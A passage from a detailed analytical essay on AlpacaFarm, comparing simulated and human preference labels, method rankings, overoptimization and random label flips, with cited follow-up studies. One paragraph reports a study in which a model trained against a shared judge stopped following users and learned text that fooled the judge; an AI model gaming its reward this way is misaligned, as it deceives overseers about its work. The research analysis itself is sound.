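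They tried this with GPT-4o mini on two datasets. For film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with and without the model, and the model passed ($p=0.004$). For judgments of whether politicians' statements were true, alpha was 0.098 among people and 0.100 with the model, but the model failed ($p=0.155$). They attribute the failure to fact-checking being harder to imitate, but the test may have been too insensitive to show this. The human groups had 43 members who barely agreed with each other, so replacing one of them changes alpha little, and even random labels only lowered it to 0.090. The acceptable margin was also very uncertain, at 0.034 plus or minus 0.030.

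The p-values are also a problem. The t-test uses the number of resamplings of the same labels as its sample size, so a researcher can shrink the p-value just by resampling more. On the film ratings, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamplings rose.

These tests improve on an informal comparison because they set a standard for passing and account for chance. None of the three papers applies its test to AlpacaFarm's labels. All three tests use one model label per item, so they can't measure annotator variance, which needs repeated labels for the same pair. Omar and colleagues leave a comparison of the full spread of model and human labels to future work.

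Passing the three tests would also not show that a training experiment will give the same result with simulated labels as with human ones. The tests only measure how much the labels agree, and as with win rates, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Over thousands of labels, a reward model can average out much of the random error. But if the simulated labels consistently favor length more than human labels do, the reward model will learn that bias, and so will every model trained against it.

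## Whether simulated and human raters rank training methods alike

Researchers who use AlpacaFarm mostly want to know which training method to choose. To test whether the simulator is good enough for this, Dubois and colleagues compared the methods in two experiments. In the simulated experiment, they trained a model with each method on labels from the training annotator and measured its win rate with the evaluation annotator. In the human experiment, crowdworkers provided the training labels and compared each model's answers with the reference model's. Both experiments used the same SFT model, response pairs and evaluation instructions. If the simulator is good enough, the two sets of win rates should rank the methods in the same order.

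Four preference-learning methods went through both experiments.

| Method | How it uses the labels |
|---|---|
| PPO | Through the reward model, by reinforcement learning |
| Best-of-1024 | Through the reward model, as best-of-n with 1,024 draws |
| Expert iteration | Fine-tunes the SFT model on answers that best-of-n selected, so that a single draw gives a similar answer |
| Binary FeedME | Fine-tunes the SFT model on the preferred response in each pair, without a reward model |

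Dubois and colleagues tuned the methods in simulation first, then searched only the ranges of settings that had worked there when they ran the human experiment, which is how they expect other researchers to use the simulator. Some retuning was still necessary. PPO's penalty for drifting from the SFT model went from 0.002 with simulated labels to 0.02 with human ones, partly because the two reward models gave scores on different scales. The test therefore compares methods at settings that suit each kind of label, and it doesn't show that a setting found in simulation will carry over unchanged.

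### A rank correlation of 0.98

The paper's abstract mentions eleven models, but only ten have both a simulated and a human win rate.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | Simulated rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 | 2 | 3 |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | 5 | 5 |
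| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 | 6 | 7 |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 | 7 | 6 |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | 8 | 8 |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 | 9 | 9 |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |

SFT 10k is the SFT model from which all four methods start. SFT 52k is the original Alpaca model, fine-tuned on all 52,000 examples.

The Spearman correlation depends only on the ranks. If $d$ is the difference between a system's two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems, then

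$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Four systems are out of place by one rank each, so $\sum d^2=4$ and

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\times 4}{10\times 99}=0.976$$

which rounds to the 0.98 that Dubois and colleagues report. They also give a figure for the six models that they fine-tuned or reranked themselves. Only the two SFT models change places in that group, so $\rho=1-12/210=0.94$. On the project's web page, Dubois and colleagues write that this match makes conclusions drawn in simulation likely to hold in practice.

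Six of the ten systems provide little evidence about training on simulated labels. Dubois and colleagues did not train GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 or LLaMA 7B in either experiment, and the two SFT models are identical in both because supervised fine-tuning uses no preference labels. Comparing these six systems only tests whether simulated annotators and people agree about finished models. Some of those judgments are very easy, since GPT-4 and LLaMA 7B are 68 points apart in simulation and 63 with people. Such wide gaps make a high rank correlation easier to reach.

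The four preference-learning methods rank in the same order in both the simulated and human experiments. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would match the human order 1 time in 24. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because expert iteration learns to imitate the answers that best-of-n selects, and few people would expect it to do better than best-of-1024. If we count only the orders that put best-of-1024 ahead of expert iteration, the chance of a match is 1 in 12.

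A simulator could also get this order right without closely resembling people. If PPO is the most effective method for optimizing whatever labels it gets, it might come first with any reasonably consistent rater, including one that always picks the longer answer. Dubois and colleagues did not report such a control. But not every simulator produces this order. When the single GPT-4 annotator supplied both the labels and the ratings, best-of-1024 came out well ahead of PPO.

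### How much each method gained

Ranks discard the size of the differences, so it helps to compare each method's gain over the SFT 10k model.

| Method | Gain in simulation (points) | Gain with people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

Each win rate for these models has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is what 805 independent verdicts would give. If the errors in two win rates are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.7^2+1.7^2}\approx 2.4$ points, so it must be about 4.7 points to pass the usual 95% threshold. The real threshold may be somewhat lower, since all the models answer the same instructions and an instruction that is hard for one model is often hard for another. However, these standard errors leave out variation between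 training runs. A second PPO run with a different random seed could have a different win rate.

PPO and best-of-1024 improve on the SFT model in both experiments by more than chance would explain. PPO's two gains are almost equal.

Simulated and human raters agree less closely on the other two methods. Expert iteration just passes the threshold in simulation, but its gain with human raters is too small to distinguish from zero. Binary FeedME seems harmless in simulation but makes the model clearly worse according to human raters. A researcher with only the simulated results would correctly prefer PPO to both, but might wrongly conclude that expert iteration is a dependable improvement or that binary FeedME does no damage.

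These discrepancies could still be partly chance. The 6.3-point gap between binary FeedME's two results depends on four win rates and has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so it falls just short of statistical significance. Both human results are also measured against the SFT 10k model. If chance raised that model's 44.3% win rate among crowdworkers, expert iteration's gain is too low and binary FeedME's loss is too large. Measured against SFT 52k instead, the human results would be +5.0 points for expert iteration and −2.8 for binary FeedME.

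The order of the best methods is also less certain than the correlation suggests. PPO leads best-of-1024 by 1.8 points in simulation and 4.4 points with human raters, and neither lead exceeds the threshold. Even if the simulated win rates in the table were exactly right, a new set of 805 instructions would reproduce the order of the four methods only about two times in three, assuming independent errors.

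Differences between methods were generally smaller with simulated raters than with human raters. PPO and binary FeedME were 17.2 points apart with human raters and 10.2 points apart with simulated ones. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many instructions, which is affordable at the simulator's prices.

The choice of instructions seems to matter little, at least for simple requests. Dubois and colleagues computed simulated win rates for eleven systems on 200 instructions that people had typed into the Alpaca demo. These closely matched the win rates on the 805 public instructions ($R^2=0.97$). The evaluation annotator did all the rating, so this check tests the instructions, not the rater.

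### The two reversals

The simulated annotators put SFT 52k ahead of SFT 10k by 2.5 points, while human raters put it 3.6 points behind. Dubois and colleagues don't consider the disagreement a major mistake, because they wouldn't expect more fine-tuning data to make the model much worse. The standard errors support this view, since neither gap passes the threshold.

The reversal of ChatGPT and PPO is more serious, although each reversal adds the same amount to $\sum d^2$. People preferred PPO by 2.2 points, which is close to a tie, while the simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT by 14.6 points, about six standard errors. The two results differ by nearly 17 points, far more than chance would produce.

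Dubois and colleagues think the human result is the anomaly, because they don't expect a seven-billion-parameter model to beat ChatGPT by much. They had asked ChatGPT for answers under 1,000 characters to fit the simulated annotators' prompts, and both kinds of rater prefer longer answers. In *AlpacaEval*, which uses a slightly different annotator, ChatGPT without the length limit has a win rate of 89% and the PPO model 44%.

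The limit may well explain why ChatGPT did worse than expected. It doesn't explain why people and simulated annotators disagreed, since both favor length to about the same degree. It's also unclear that the limit made ChatGPT's answers shorter than PPO's. PPO's answers averaged 637 characters, so ChatGPT had room to write more. (The paper gives the figure in tokens, but this must be a slip, because the models stopped after 300 tokens.)

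Another possible cause is that the simulated annotators prefer text from their own model, since nine of the 13 run on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. GPT-4 and ChatGPT have simulated win rates 9.2 and 8.5 points higher than their human win rates, while all six models that Dubois and colleagues trained or reranked have lower simulated win rates than human ones. The same pattern would appear if the simulated annotators noticed factual errors in the smaller models' answers that crowdworkers missed. Either way, a simulated comparison between two methods applied to the same base model is safer to trust than a comparison between one of them and an OpenAI model.

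### Methods that people never rated

Three methods have only simulated win rates. The most interesting is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on the preference labels without a separate reward model and is simpler to run than PPO. Its simulated win rate tied with PPO's at 46.8%. Dubois and colleagues did not run DPO in the human experiment, so the results don't show whether the tie holds with human labels.

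The other two methods did worse than the SFT model in simulation. Quark, which repeatedly trains the model on its own highest-scoring responses, reached 35.6%. Binary reward conditioning, which trains the model on responses marked as preferred or not preferred and then asks it for the preferred kind, reached 32.4%. Dubois and colleagues left both out of the human evaluation because they had performed poorly during development.

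This was a sensible way to save money, but it limits what the test can detect. If the simulator underrates a method that would do well with human labels, researchers will drop it before any person sees its output. Binary FeedME is the only method in the human experiment that showed no gain in simulation. People agreed that it wasn't an improvement, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often the simulator rejects good methods.

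### Separating the labels from the rater

The two experiments differ in both the source of the training labels and the rater of the finished model. Separating the two effects takes four measurements for each method. For PPO they stand as follows:

| | Simulated annotators rate the model | People rate the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated labels | 46.8% | Reported for PPO but not for the other three methods |
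| Trained on human labels | Not reported | 55.1% |

The ranking test compares the top-left cell with the bottom-right cell, which differ in both labels and raters, so we can't tell which of the two caused a difference in win rate. PPO's win rate is 8.3 points higher in the human experiment, but people also rated the same SFT 10k model 7.6 points higher than the simulated annotators did. This suggests that the raters account for nearly all of PPO's difference. The labels also matter a great deal, because people liked the PPO model trained on simulated labels no better than the SFT model.

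The simulator may still rank the training methods correctly, and training on simulated feedback sometimes produces output that people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), people chose the trained model's sales pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 cases.

The missing measurements would be inexpensive. The evaluation annotator could rate the models trained on human labels with all four methods for $40, at about $10 per model. Human ratings of the models trained on simulated labels with the other three methods would cost about $730 at AlpacaFarm's prices. Together, these ratings would show whether the rankings match because simulated labels produce models similar to those trained on human labels, because simulated ratings agree with human ratings, or because errors in the simulated labels and ratings cancel out.

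### Changing the labels and keeping human raters

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined which measurable qualities of a reward model predict how well it trains a language model. The study kept the training method and the human raters fixed and changed only the source of the labels.

Frick and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already gone through preference training, and drew 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models then scored the responses. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-ranked response became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train one copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

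Separately, they tested the reward models on 16,038 earlier human votes between pairs of responses from 20 well-known language models. They measured how often each reward model agreed with individual human votes and how closely its ranking of the 20 models matched the human ranking.

| Reward model | Agreement with single votes | Spearman correlation for 20 models | Arena score of the model it trained |
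|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained copy scored 1178, and each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The best trained model leads the untrained one by 38 points, which means winning about 55% of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement. The source of the labels can therefore determine whether preference training works, even when the method stays the same.

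Skill at ranking finished models had almost no relation to success in training. Skywork-27B matched the human ranking of the 20 models best, but the model it trained was no better than the untrained copy. InternLM2-7B ranked the 20 models much less accurately but trained the third-best model. Across the nine, the Arena scores correlate at about 0.7 with agreement on single votes and at about −0.05 with the Spearman figures. The benchmark's web page, *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, suggests that agreement on single votes may be the better measure for training and the Spearman correlation for evaluation.

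Six of the ten systems behind AlpacaFarm's 0.98 correlation test whether the simulated annotators can rank finished models. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a rater's ability to do this barely predicted how good its training labels would be.

Agreement on single votes doesn't reliably predict training success either. Always picking the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models achieved, yet one of those three, OffsetBias-8B, trained the fourth-best model. With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.7 is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.1 to 0.9. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories, such as mathematics or coding, often predicted success better than its average did. They suggest that a language model in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

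The experiment didn't include a copy of the base model trained directly on human votes, so it can't show how much worse a simulated source is than a human one. Frick and colleagues also caution that their results come from a single base model and from DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses. PPO generates new responses during training and may need a reward model with different qualities.

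### Partial repetitions with newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full AlpacaFarm test, in which several methods are trained on both simulated and human labels and rated by both simulated and human raters. The closest studies vary the rater but not the training labels.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people from 52 countries to compare four versions of a Llama model. One was the standard version, and a second received a description of the user in its prompt. The researchers trained a third on preferences pooled from many people, and a fourth on the same data with an adjustment for each user. Every participant talked to all four without knowing which was which and then ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using that person's profile, and ranked the same four versions.

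When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the models in the same overall order as the participants did, with the personalized model first and the prompted one last. When it read the participants' conversations instead, it swapped the top two, a small error because the participants' own rankings did not clearly separate those models. GPT-4o's estimates of the four models' strengths correlated with the human estimates at 0.98 in one version and 0.99 in the other, though correlations this high are easier to reach with only four models.

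GPT-4o was much worse at predicting individuals. It identified a participant's favorite model 32% of the time from its own conversations and 40% of the time from the participant's, compared with 25% for guessing. Kirk and colleagues set a ceiling by comparing participants' rankings with the scores they gave the same models, and the favorites matched 69% of the time. A simulator can therefore get the average ranking right while being wrong about most individuals, which may be good enough for choosing between training methods but not for personalizing a model.

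*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found similar agreement on a smaller scale. Four people and an automatic judge compared models trained on cheaply extended preference labels with two alternatives, and they agreed on which model was better in all six comparisons. However, one alternative was a random baseline, which should be easy to beat.

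Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found less agreement between simulated and human users, though they tested prompting methods rather than preference training. Their system wrote summaries for a particular audience and used each user's edits to try to reduce the editing needed next time. With GPT-4o as the user, both versions of the system did better than one that did not learn from edits. With 30 people, only one version improved over time, and Gröner and Chiou hesitate to call it better because the people in that group mostly deleted sentences. Each version had only 8 to 13 human users, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. But the simulated users did edit differently, and their revised summaries for children averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for the people's.

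## Whether the simulator reproduces the overoptimization seen with human raters

The ranking test compared the methods at one setting each, so it can't show whether researchers can also use the simulator to decide when to stop optimizing. To check this, Dubois and colleagues ran their three most effective methods at increasing strength and looked for the point where win rates stopped improving.

### Three methods pushed further

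The methods were PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration. PPO gets stronger with more training steps, and the other two with more draws. For each of three sources of labels, Dubois and colleagues plotted each resulting model's win rate against its average reward-model score on the evaluation instructions.

| Source of labels | Rater of the trained models | PPO | Best-of-n | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
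| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Rose, then fell | Rose, then fell | Leveled off |
| Training annotator | Evaluation annotator | Rose, then fell | Rose, then fell | Leveled off |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Single GPT-4 annotator | Kept rising | Kept rising | Kept rising |

In the human experiment, crowdworkers rated PPO after 40, 80 and 200 steps, and rated best-of-n and expert iteration at n = 4, 16 and 128. At $242 per model, these nine evaluations cost about $2,200. The simulated experiment covered a wider range, with PPO from 20 to 200 steps and best-of-n from n = 1 to 1,024.

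PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 scheduled training steps with both human and simulated labels. The best n for best-of-n was about 16. Expert iteration may have leveled off without falling because it was less effective at raising the reward-model score.

Three settings per method are enough to show a decline but not to locate the peak precisely. If 16 draws do better than 4 or 128, the true peak could be anywhere between 4 and 128. Each human win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a small drop from one setting to the next could be due to chance. In their conference slides, Dubois and colleagues describe "severe" overoptimization with human labels and "little to no" overoptimization with GPT-4 labels.

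Answer lengths suggest that the human and simulated declines differ somewhat. PPO's answers got shorter with human labels, averaging 683 characters at step 40, 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200, but grew with simulated labels, from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80. Because crowdworkers tend to choose the longer response, part of the human decline may come from answers getting shorter. The difference in length may come from PPO's drift penalty, which was ten times weaker in simulation. Best-of-n has no such penalty, and its answer lengths were nearly the same in both experiments (565 and 571 characters at n = 16).

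The single GPT-4 annotator would have misled a researcher about when to stop optimizing, and it would have favored whichever method used the most computation. It ranked best-of-1024 far ahead of PPO, a ranking that Dubois and colleagues say strongly disagrees with the human results.

That comparison is flawed because people probably never rated best-of-1024. The human ratings in this experiment stop at n = 128. The paper's main results list a human win rate of 50.7% for best-of-1024, the figure used in the ranking comparison above, but a later table lists 51% for best-of-16 as the best human result apart from PPO. The 50.7% therefore probably belongs to best-of-16. Even so, a win for best-of-1024 is unlikely, because PPO's best human win rate was 55% and best-of-n was already past its peak with human raters at 128 draws.

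### Separating the flips from the pool

To separate the effect of the label flips from that of the annotator pool, Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four kinds of labels and measured best-of-n win rates up to n = 1,024.

| Source of labels | No flips | 25% flips |
|---|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Kept rising | Appeared to decline |
| Pool of 13 annotators | Kept rising | Declined most clearly |

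The overoptimization came mostly from the flips. Without them, the pool's win rates kept rising, even though its labels are much less consistent than those of a single GPT-4 prompt. Adding flips seemed to produce a decline even with the single prompt.

The GPT-4 annotator rated the models in the top row, and the evaluation annotator rated those in the bottom row. Adding flips therefore changes only the training labels. Replacing the single prompt with the pool changes both the training labels and the rater, so the evidence that the pool strengthens the decline is more confounded than the evidence about flips.

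Dubois and colleagues then tried flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and found that 25% was the lowest rate that produced a decline. Overoptimization grew more or less steadily with the rate.

A later experiment found a similar effect with a different source of labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether combining five reward models would prevent overoptimization. It used AlpacaFarm's human-trained reward model as a gold reward model and trained small reward models on its labels, either unchanged or with 25% reversed. With unchanged labels, averaging the five scores prevented a decline in best-of-n performance at up to 12,500 draws. With 25% reversed, averaging was not enough, but more cautious ways of combining the scores still worked.

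### Calibration and prediction

Dubois and colleagues chose the 25% flip rate because it produced the decline, so the decline isn't independent evidence that the simulator behaves like people. They would presumably have used 17.5% if that had been enough, or 35% if only that had worked, and the simulated curve would have turned down in either case.

The slides also describe Dubois and colleagues simulating human variance "to capture the overfitting behavior" after GPT-4's feedback led to little overoptimization. In the supplement to the conference paper, they acknowledge that "substantial amounts of noise had to be injected" before simulated rankings of methods matched human ones. The rank correlation of 0.98 therefore isn't a fully independent test either. They don't report the full ranking without flips, so we can't tell how much the noise improved the correlation.

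Simulators are normally calibrated, but it matters which measurement the researcher fits. Nguyen and colleagues fitted their noise to variation in people's ratings, so its effect on training was a prediction. Dubois and colleagues could similarly have chosen the flip rate that matched the crowdworkers' annotator variance and then checked whether win rates declined.

That prediction would probably have failed. A flip rate of about 11% would have made the simulator as consistent as the crowdworkers. Even a rate of 17.5%, which makes it less consistent than they are, produced no decline in win rate by n = 1,024, while human win rates were past their peak by n = 128.

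One possible reason is that the crowdworkers were less consistent on the training pairs, which are often closer, than on the evaluation pairs used to measure their variance. Human labels may also damage a reward model in ways that randomly flipped labels don't, or the evaluation annotator may miss faults that people notice. Dubois and colleagues claim only that variability is part of the cause.

Software developers have also run into this problem when calibrating model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that tuned a judge on 10 cases, and the judge came to fit those cases rather than human judgment in general. Agreement with humans on the tuning cases is therefore weak evidence of agreement on new ones.

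Some of AlpacaFarm's match with the human results is still informative. The reported tests of flip rates used only best-of-n, so the results for PPO and expert iteration are closer to a prediction. PPO peaked within the same range of steps in the simulated and human experiments, and expert iteration leveled off in both. This support is modest because all three methods optimize the same reward model and would tend to suffer from the same errors. PPO's steps are also hard to compare directly because the drift penalties differed.

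In the experiments without flips, neither a good GPT-4 prompt nor a varied annotator pool was enough to produce a decline within 1,024 draws, and nobody chose those settings to make the curves rise. AlpacaFarm gives researchers a simulator in which overoptimization happens, which they need to test remedies for it.

A stronger test would be to keep the flip rate at 25% while changing the base model, the instructions or the group of raters, and to predict where the human curve will start to fall before collecting any human ratings. Dubois and colleagues expect the best setting to depend on the raters. They suggest in the supplement that a more consistent group of crowdworkers might call for less noise or a smaller pool of simulated annotators.

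Later researchers have nevertheless used 25% as a realistic value. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) adopts AlpacaFarm's noisy labels "to more closely model real-world data distributions". Coste and colleagues justify the same rate on the grounds that human annotators typically agree with each other 60% to 75% of the time. The rate is easier to defend in their experiment than in AlpacaFarm, where the simulated annotators already disagree with each other before any labels are flipped. Coste and colleagues start with a perfectly consistent gold reward model, and flipping 25% of its labels lowers its agreement with itself to 62.5%, which is within the human range.

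### One annotator for both labels and ratings

The rising GPT-4 curves have two possible explanations. GPT-4's consistent labels may have produced a better reward model, which the methods could optimize for longer without harm. Or the reward model may have learned preferences peculiar to GPT-4, so that stronger optimization produced answers that GPT-4 rated higher but people would rate lower. GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the ratings, so its curves would rise in either case.

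This doesn't make the single GPT-4 prompt an adequate simulator, because a researcher using it would see no decline where the human experiment had one, whatever the reason. But it does weaken the conclusion that consistent labels prevent overoptimization as people would judge it. The ablation has the same limitation, since it shows only that label flips cause a decline in simulated ratings.

The only reported human rating of a model trained on GPT-4 labels is for PPO at step 30, which had a win rate of 50%, compared with 44% for the SFT model. The human ratings therefore show an improvement early in the optimization but don't cover later steps.

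Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that researchers can be badly misled when the same judge supplies the training scores and evaluates the results. They had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then used the smaller judges to train language models by reinforcement learning, and used gpt-oss-120b again to rate the results.

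When the smaller judges gave a score directly, gpt-oss-120b's ratings rose and then fell, even though Liu and colleagues had added no noise to the labels. Using the same annotator for labeling and evaluation doesn't guarantee a rising curve. When the smaller judges wrote out their reasoning first, as they had learned to do from gpt-oss-120b, the ratings kept rising. But Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the highest-rated models and found that it had stopped doing what users asked and had learned to write text that fooled the judge.

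A second model judge, GPT-4.1, didn't catch the problem. It preferred this model's outputs to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing part of a public benchmark. Using another language model instead of GPT-4 as the rater might therefore not have been enough to test AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 curves. AlpacaFarm's training runs were much shorter, and there is no sign that its models failed in this way. The experiment shows only that a curve from a shared judge can rise even when the answers are useless.

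Sharing can also cause a milder bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on 30,000 responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had all three judge the results and measured how much each favored the model trained on its own responses. On their scale, a score of 20% could mean that a model wins 60% of comparisons with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other teacher. The GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 24% with one small model and 28% with another, while the GPT-4o and Llama pair scored close to zero. So the bias depends heavily on which models are involved. It may also be weaker in AlpacaFarm, where the annotator chooses between responses but doesn't write the text that the model imitates.

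Researchers still faced this problem in late 2026. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the gold judge is a language model fine-tuned on preferences derived from votes on Reddit stories. The reward models belong to the same model family as the gold judge and learn from its labels. The paper concedes that part of their measured advantage could reflect similarity to the gold judge rather than human preference. It proposes comparing the gold judge with its untuned version on outputs from early and late in training, but adds that "agreement alone would still not establish human quality or its decline."

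Human ratings of the models trained on GPT-4 labels would settle whether AlpacaFarm's simulator misses overoptimization. Crowdworkers could rate best-of-n at n = 4, 16, 128 and 1,024, and PPO at 40, 80 and 200 steps, for about $1,700 at the original prices. If their ratings kept rising, GPT-4's consistency prevented overoptimization over that range, but if they fell, GPT-4 had failed to detect the decline. Dubois and colleagues released their preference data, model checkpoints and code, so other researchers could still collect these ratings.

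*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) includes an example of such a check. Language models supplied both the training reward and the evaluation scores, so the paper's three authors rated 150 responses for harmfulness without seeing the model, the training step, or the language-model judge's score. The judge ranked the responses about as well as a held-out author did, with average Spearman correlations of 0.83 and 0.82, but rated some kinds of response as less harmful than the authors did. The authors therefore relied on the judge for changes during training, not for absolute levels. Hiding the training step is especially useful for studying overoptimization, because a rater who knows that an answer comes from late in training may expect it to be worse.

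A cheaper test, which would have cost about $110 in 2023, is to have GPT-4 rate the nine models trained on human labels. People's ratings of PPO and best-of-n fell as optimization continued. If GPT-4's ratings of the same models kept rising, the problem would be GPT-4's rating. If they fell too, GPT-4 can detect this kind of decline, and the rising curves would more likely come from training on its labels.

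## How random label flips produce overoptimization

AlpacaFarm's best-of-n win rates began to fall as optimization got stronger only when some of the training labels were randomly flipped. Dubois and colleagues suggest that variable labels degrade the reward model. Random flips favor neither response and preserve the direction of every preference on average, so the damage has to come from their effect when the number of labels is limited.

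### What flips do to a preference

The earlier calculation for a 25% flip rate works for any rate $e$. If $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B, the probability that A gets the recorded label is

$$p'=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=(1-2e)\,p+e$$

At a 25% flip rate, a 90% preference becomes 70% and a 55% preference becomes 52.5%. No preference crosses 50% as long as the flip rate is below 50%. *ROPO* (2024) proves that the best possible DPO model trained on flipped labels predicts exactly these weakened preferences. With unlimited labels, the model would still rank the two responses in each pair correctly.

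The flips also bring reward-model scores closer together, and they shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.20, which the flips halve. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2, which falls to 0.85. After the flips, no preference can exceed 75%, so no gap can exceed 1.1, however much better one response is.

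A researcher who knows the flip rate can undo this distortion. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) changes the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. At a 25% flip rate, the new loss is 1.5 times the loss for the recorded label minus half the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the original labels.

The flips must also cause errors in the order of the scores, because smaller gaps don't explain overoptimization. Best-of-n uses only the order, so it would pick the same response if every gap shrank but the order didn't change. In PPO, smaller gaps make the penalty for drifting from the SFT model relatively stronger, which should if anything delay a decline.

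### How much information the flips destroy

If raters prefer a certain style in 60% of comparisons, it takes about 100 labels to distinguish that preference from an even split by two standard errors. Randomly flipping 25% of the labels reduces the preference to 55%, and the same test then takes about 400 labels.

Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine an unknown quantity, gives the general rule. Relative to an unflipped label, a flipped one carries this share of the information:

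$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\;p(1-p)}{p'(1-p')}$$

When raters split almost evenly on a pair, $p$ and $p'$ are almost equal, so the share is close to $(1-2e)^2$, which is one quarter at a 25% flip rate. The share is smaller for pairs on which raters mostly agree.

| Preference before flips | Preference after 25% flips | Unflipped labels that 10,000 flipped ones are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52.5% | 2,500 |
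| 70% | 60% | 2,200 |
| 80% | 65% | 1,800 |
| 90% | 70% | 1,100 |

These figures come from a calculation, not an experiment on reward models. The 80% row is closest to AlpacaFarm, because a pool that favored one response 80% of the time on every pair would have the annotator variance that Dubois and colleagues measured. By this estimate, their 10,000 training labels carried about as much information as 1,800 labels from the same pool without flips. The flips halve the price of a label but remove well over half of its information, so they make sense only for a researcher who wants the noise.

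Published theory supports the general rule. Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for their corrected method, and keeping that bound fixed at a flip rate of $e$ requires about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is four times as many at a 25% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, find that the number of labels needed grows at least this fast, apart from logarithmic factors, when the model's internal representations don't clearly separate the two kinds of example. Both results cover simplified models and methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs, so they don't confirm the exact figure for AlpacaFarm's reward model.

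*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels, of which 33.6% differed from the noiseless choice. The scaling trend was the same as without noise, although the fit was slightly looser. The paper's theory predicts this trend under noise only with more comparisons, and suggests that the extra samples are needed to average out the noise.

Training longer on the same labels is unlikely to replace the lost information. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no better results than one, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons did much better. Their reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. AlpacaFarm's estimated 1,800 is close to that figure, but its models and labels were different. PPO's 10-point gain in simulation also shows that AlpacaFarm's reward model had learned something useful.

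### Why choosing the highest score selects errors

A response can get the highest score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. The more responses compete, the more a favorable error is likely to have contributed to the winner's score. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

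Let $X$ be a response's true quality, $Z$ the reward model's error and $\hat X=X+Z$ the score. If $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score $\hat x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid \hat X=\hat x]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\big(\hat x-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

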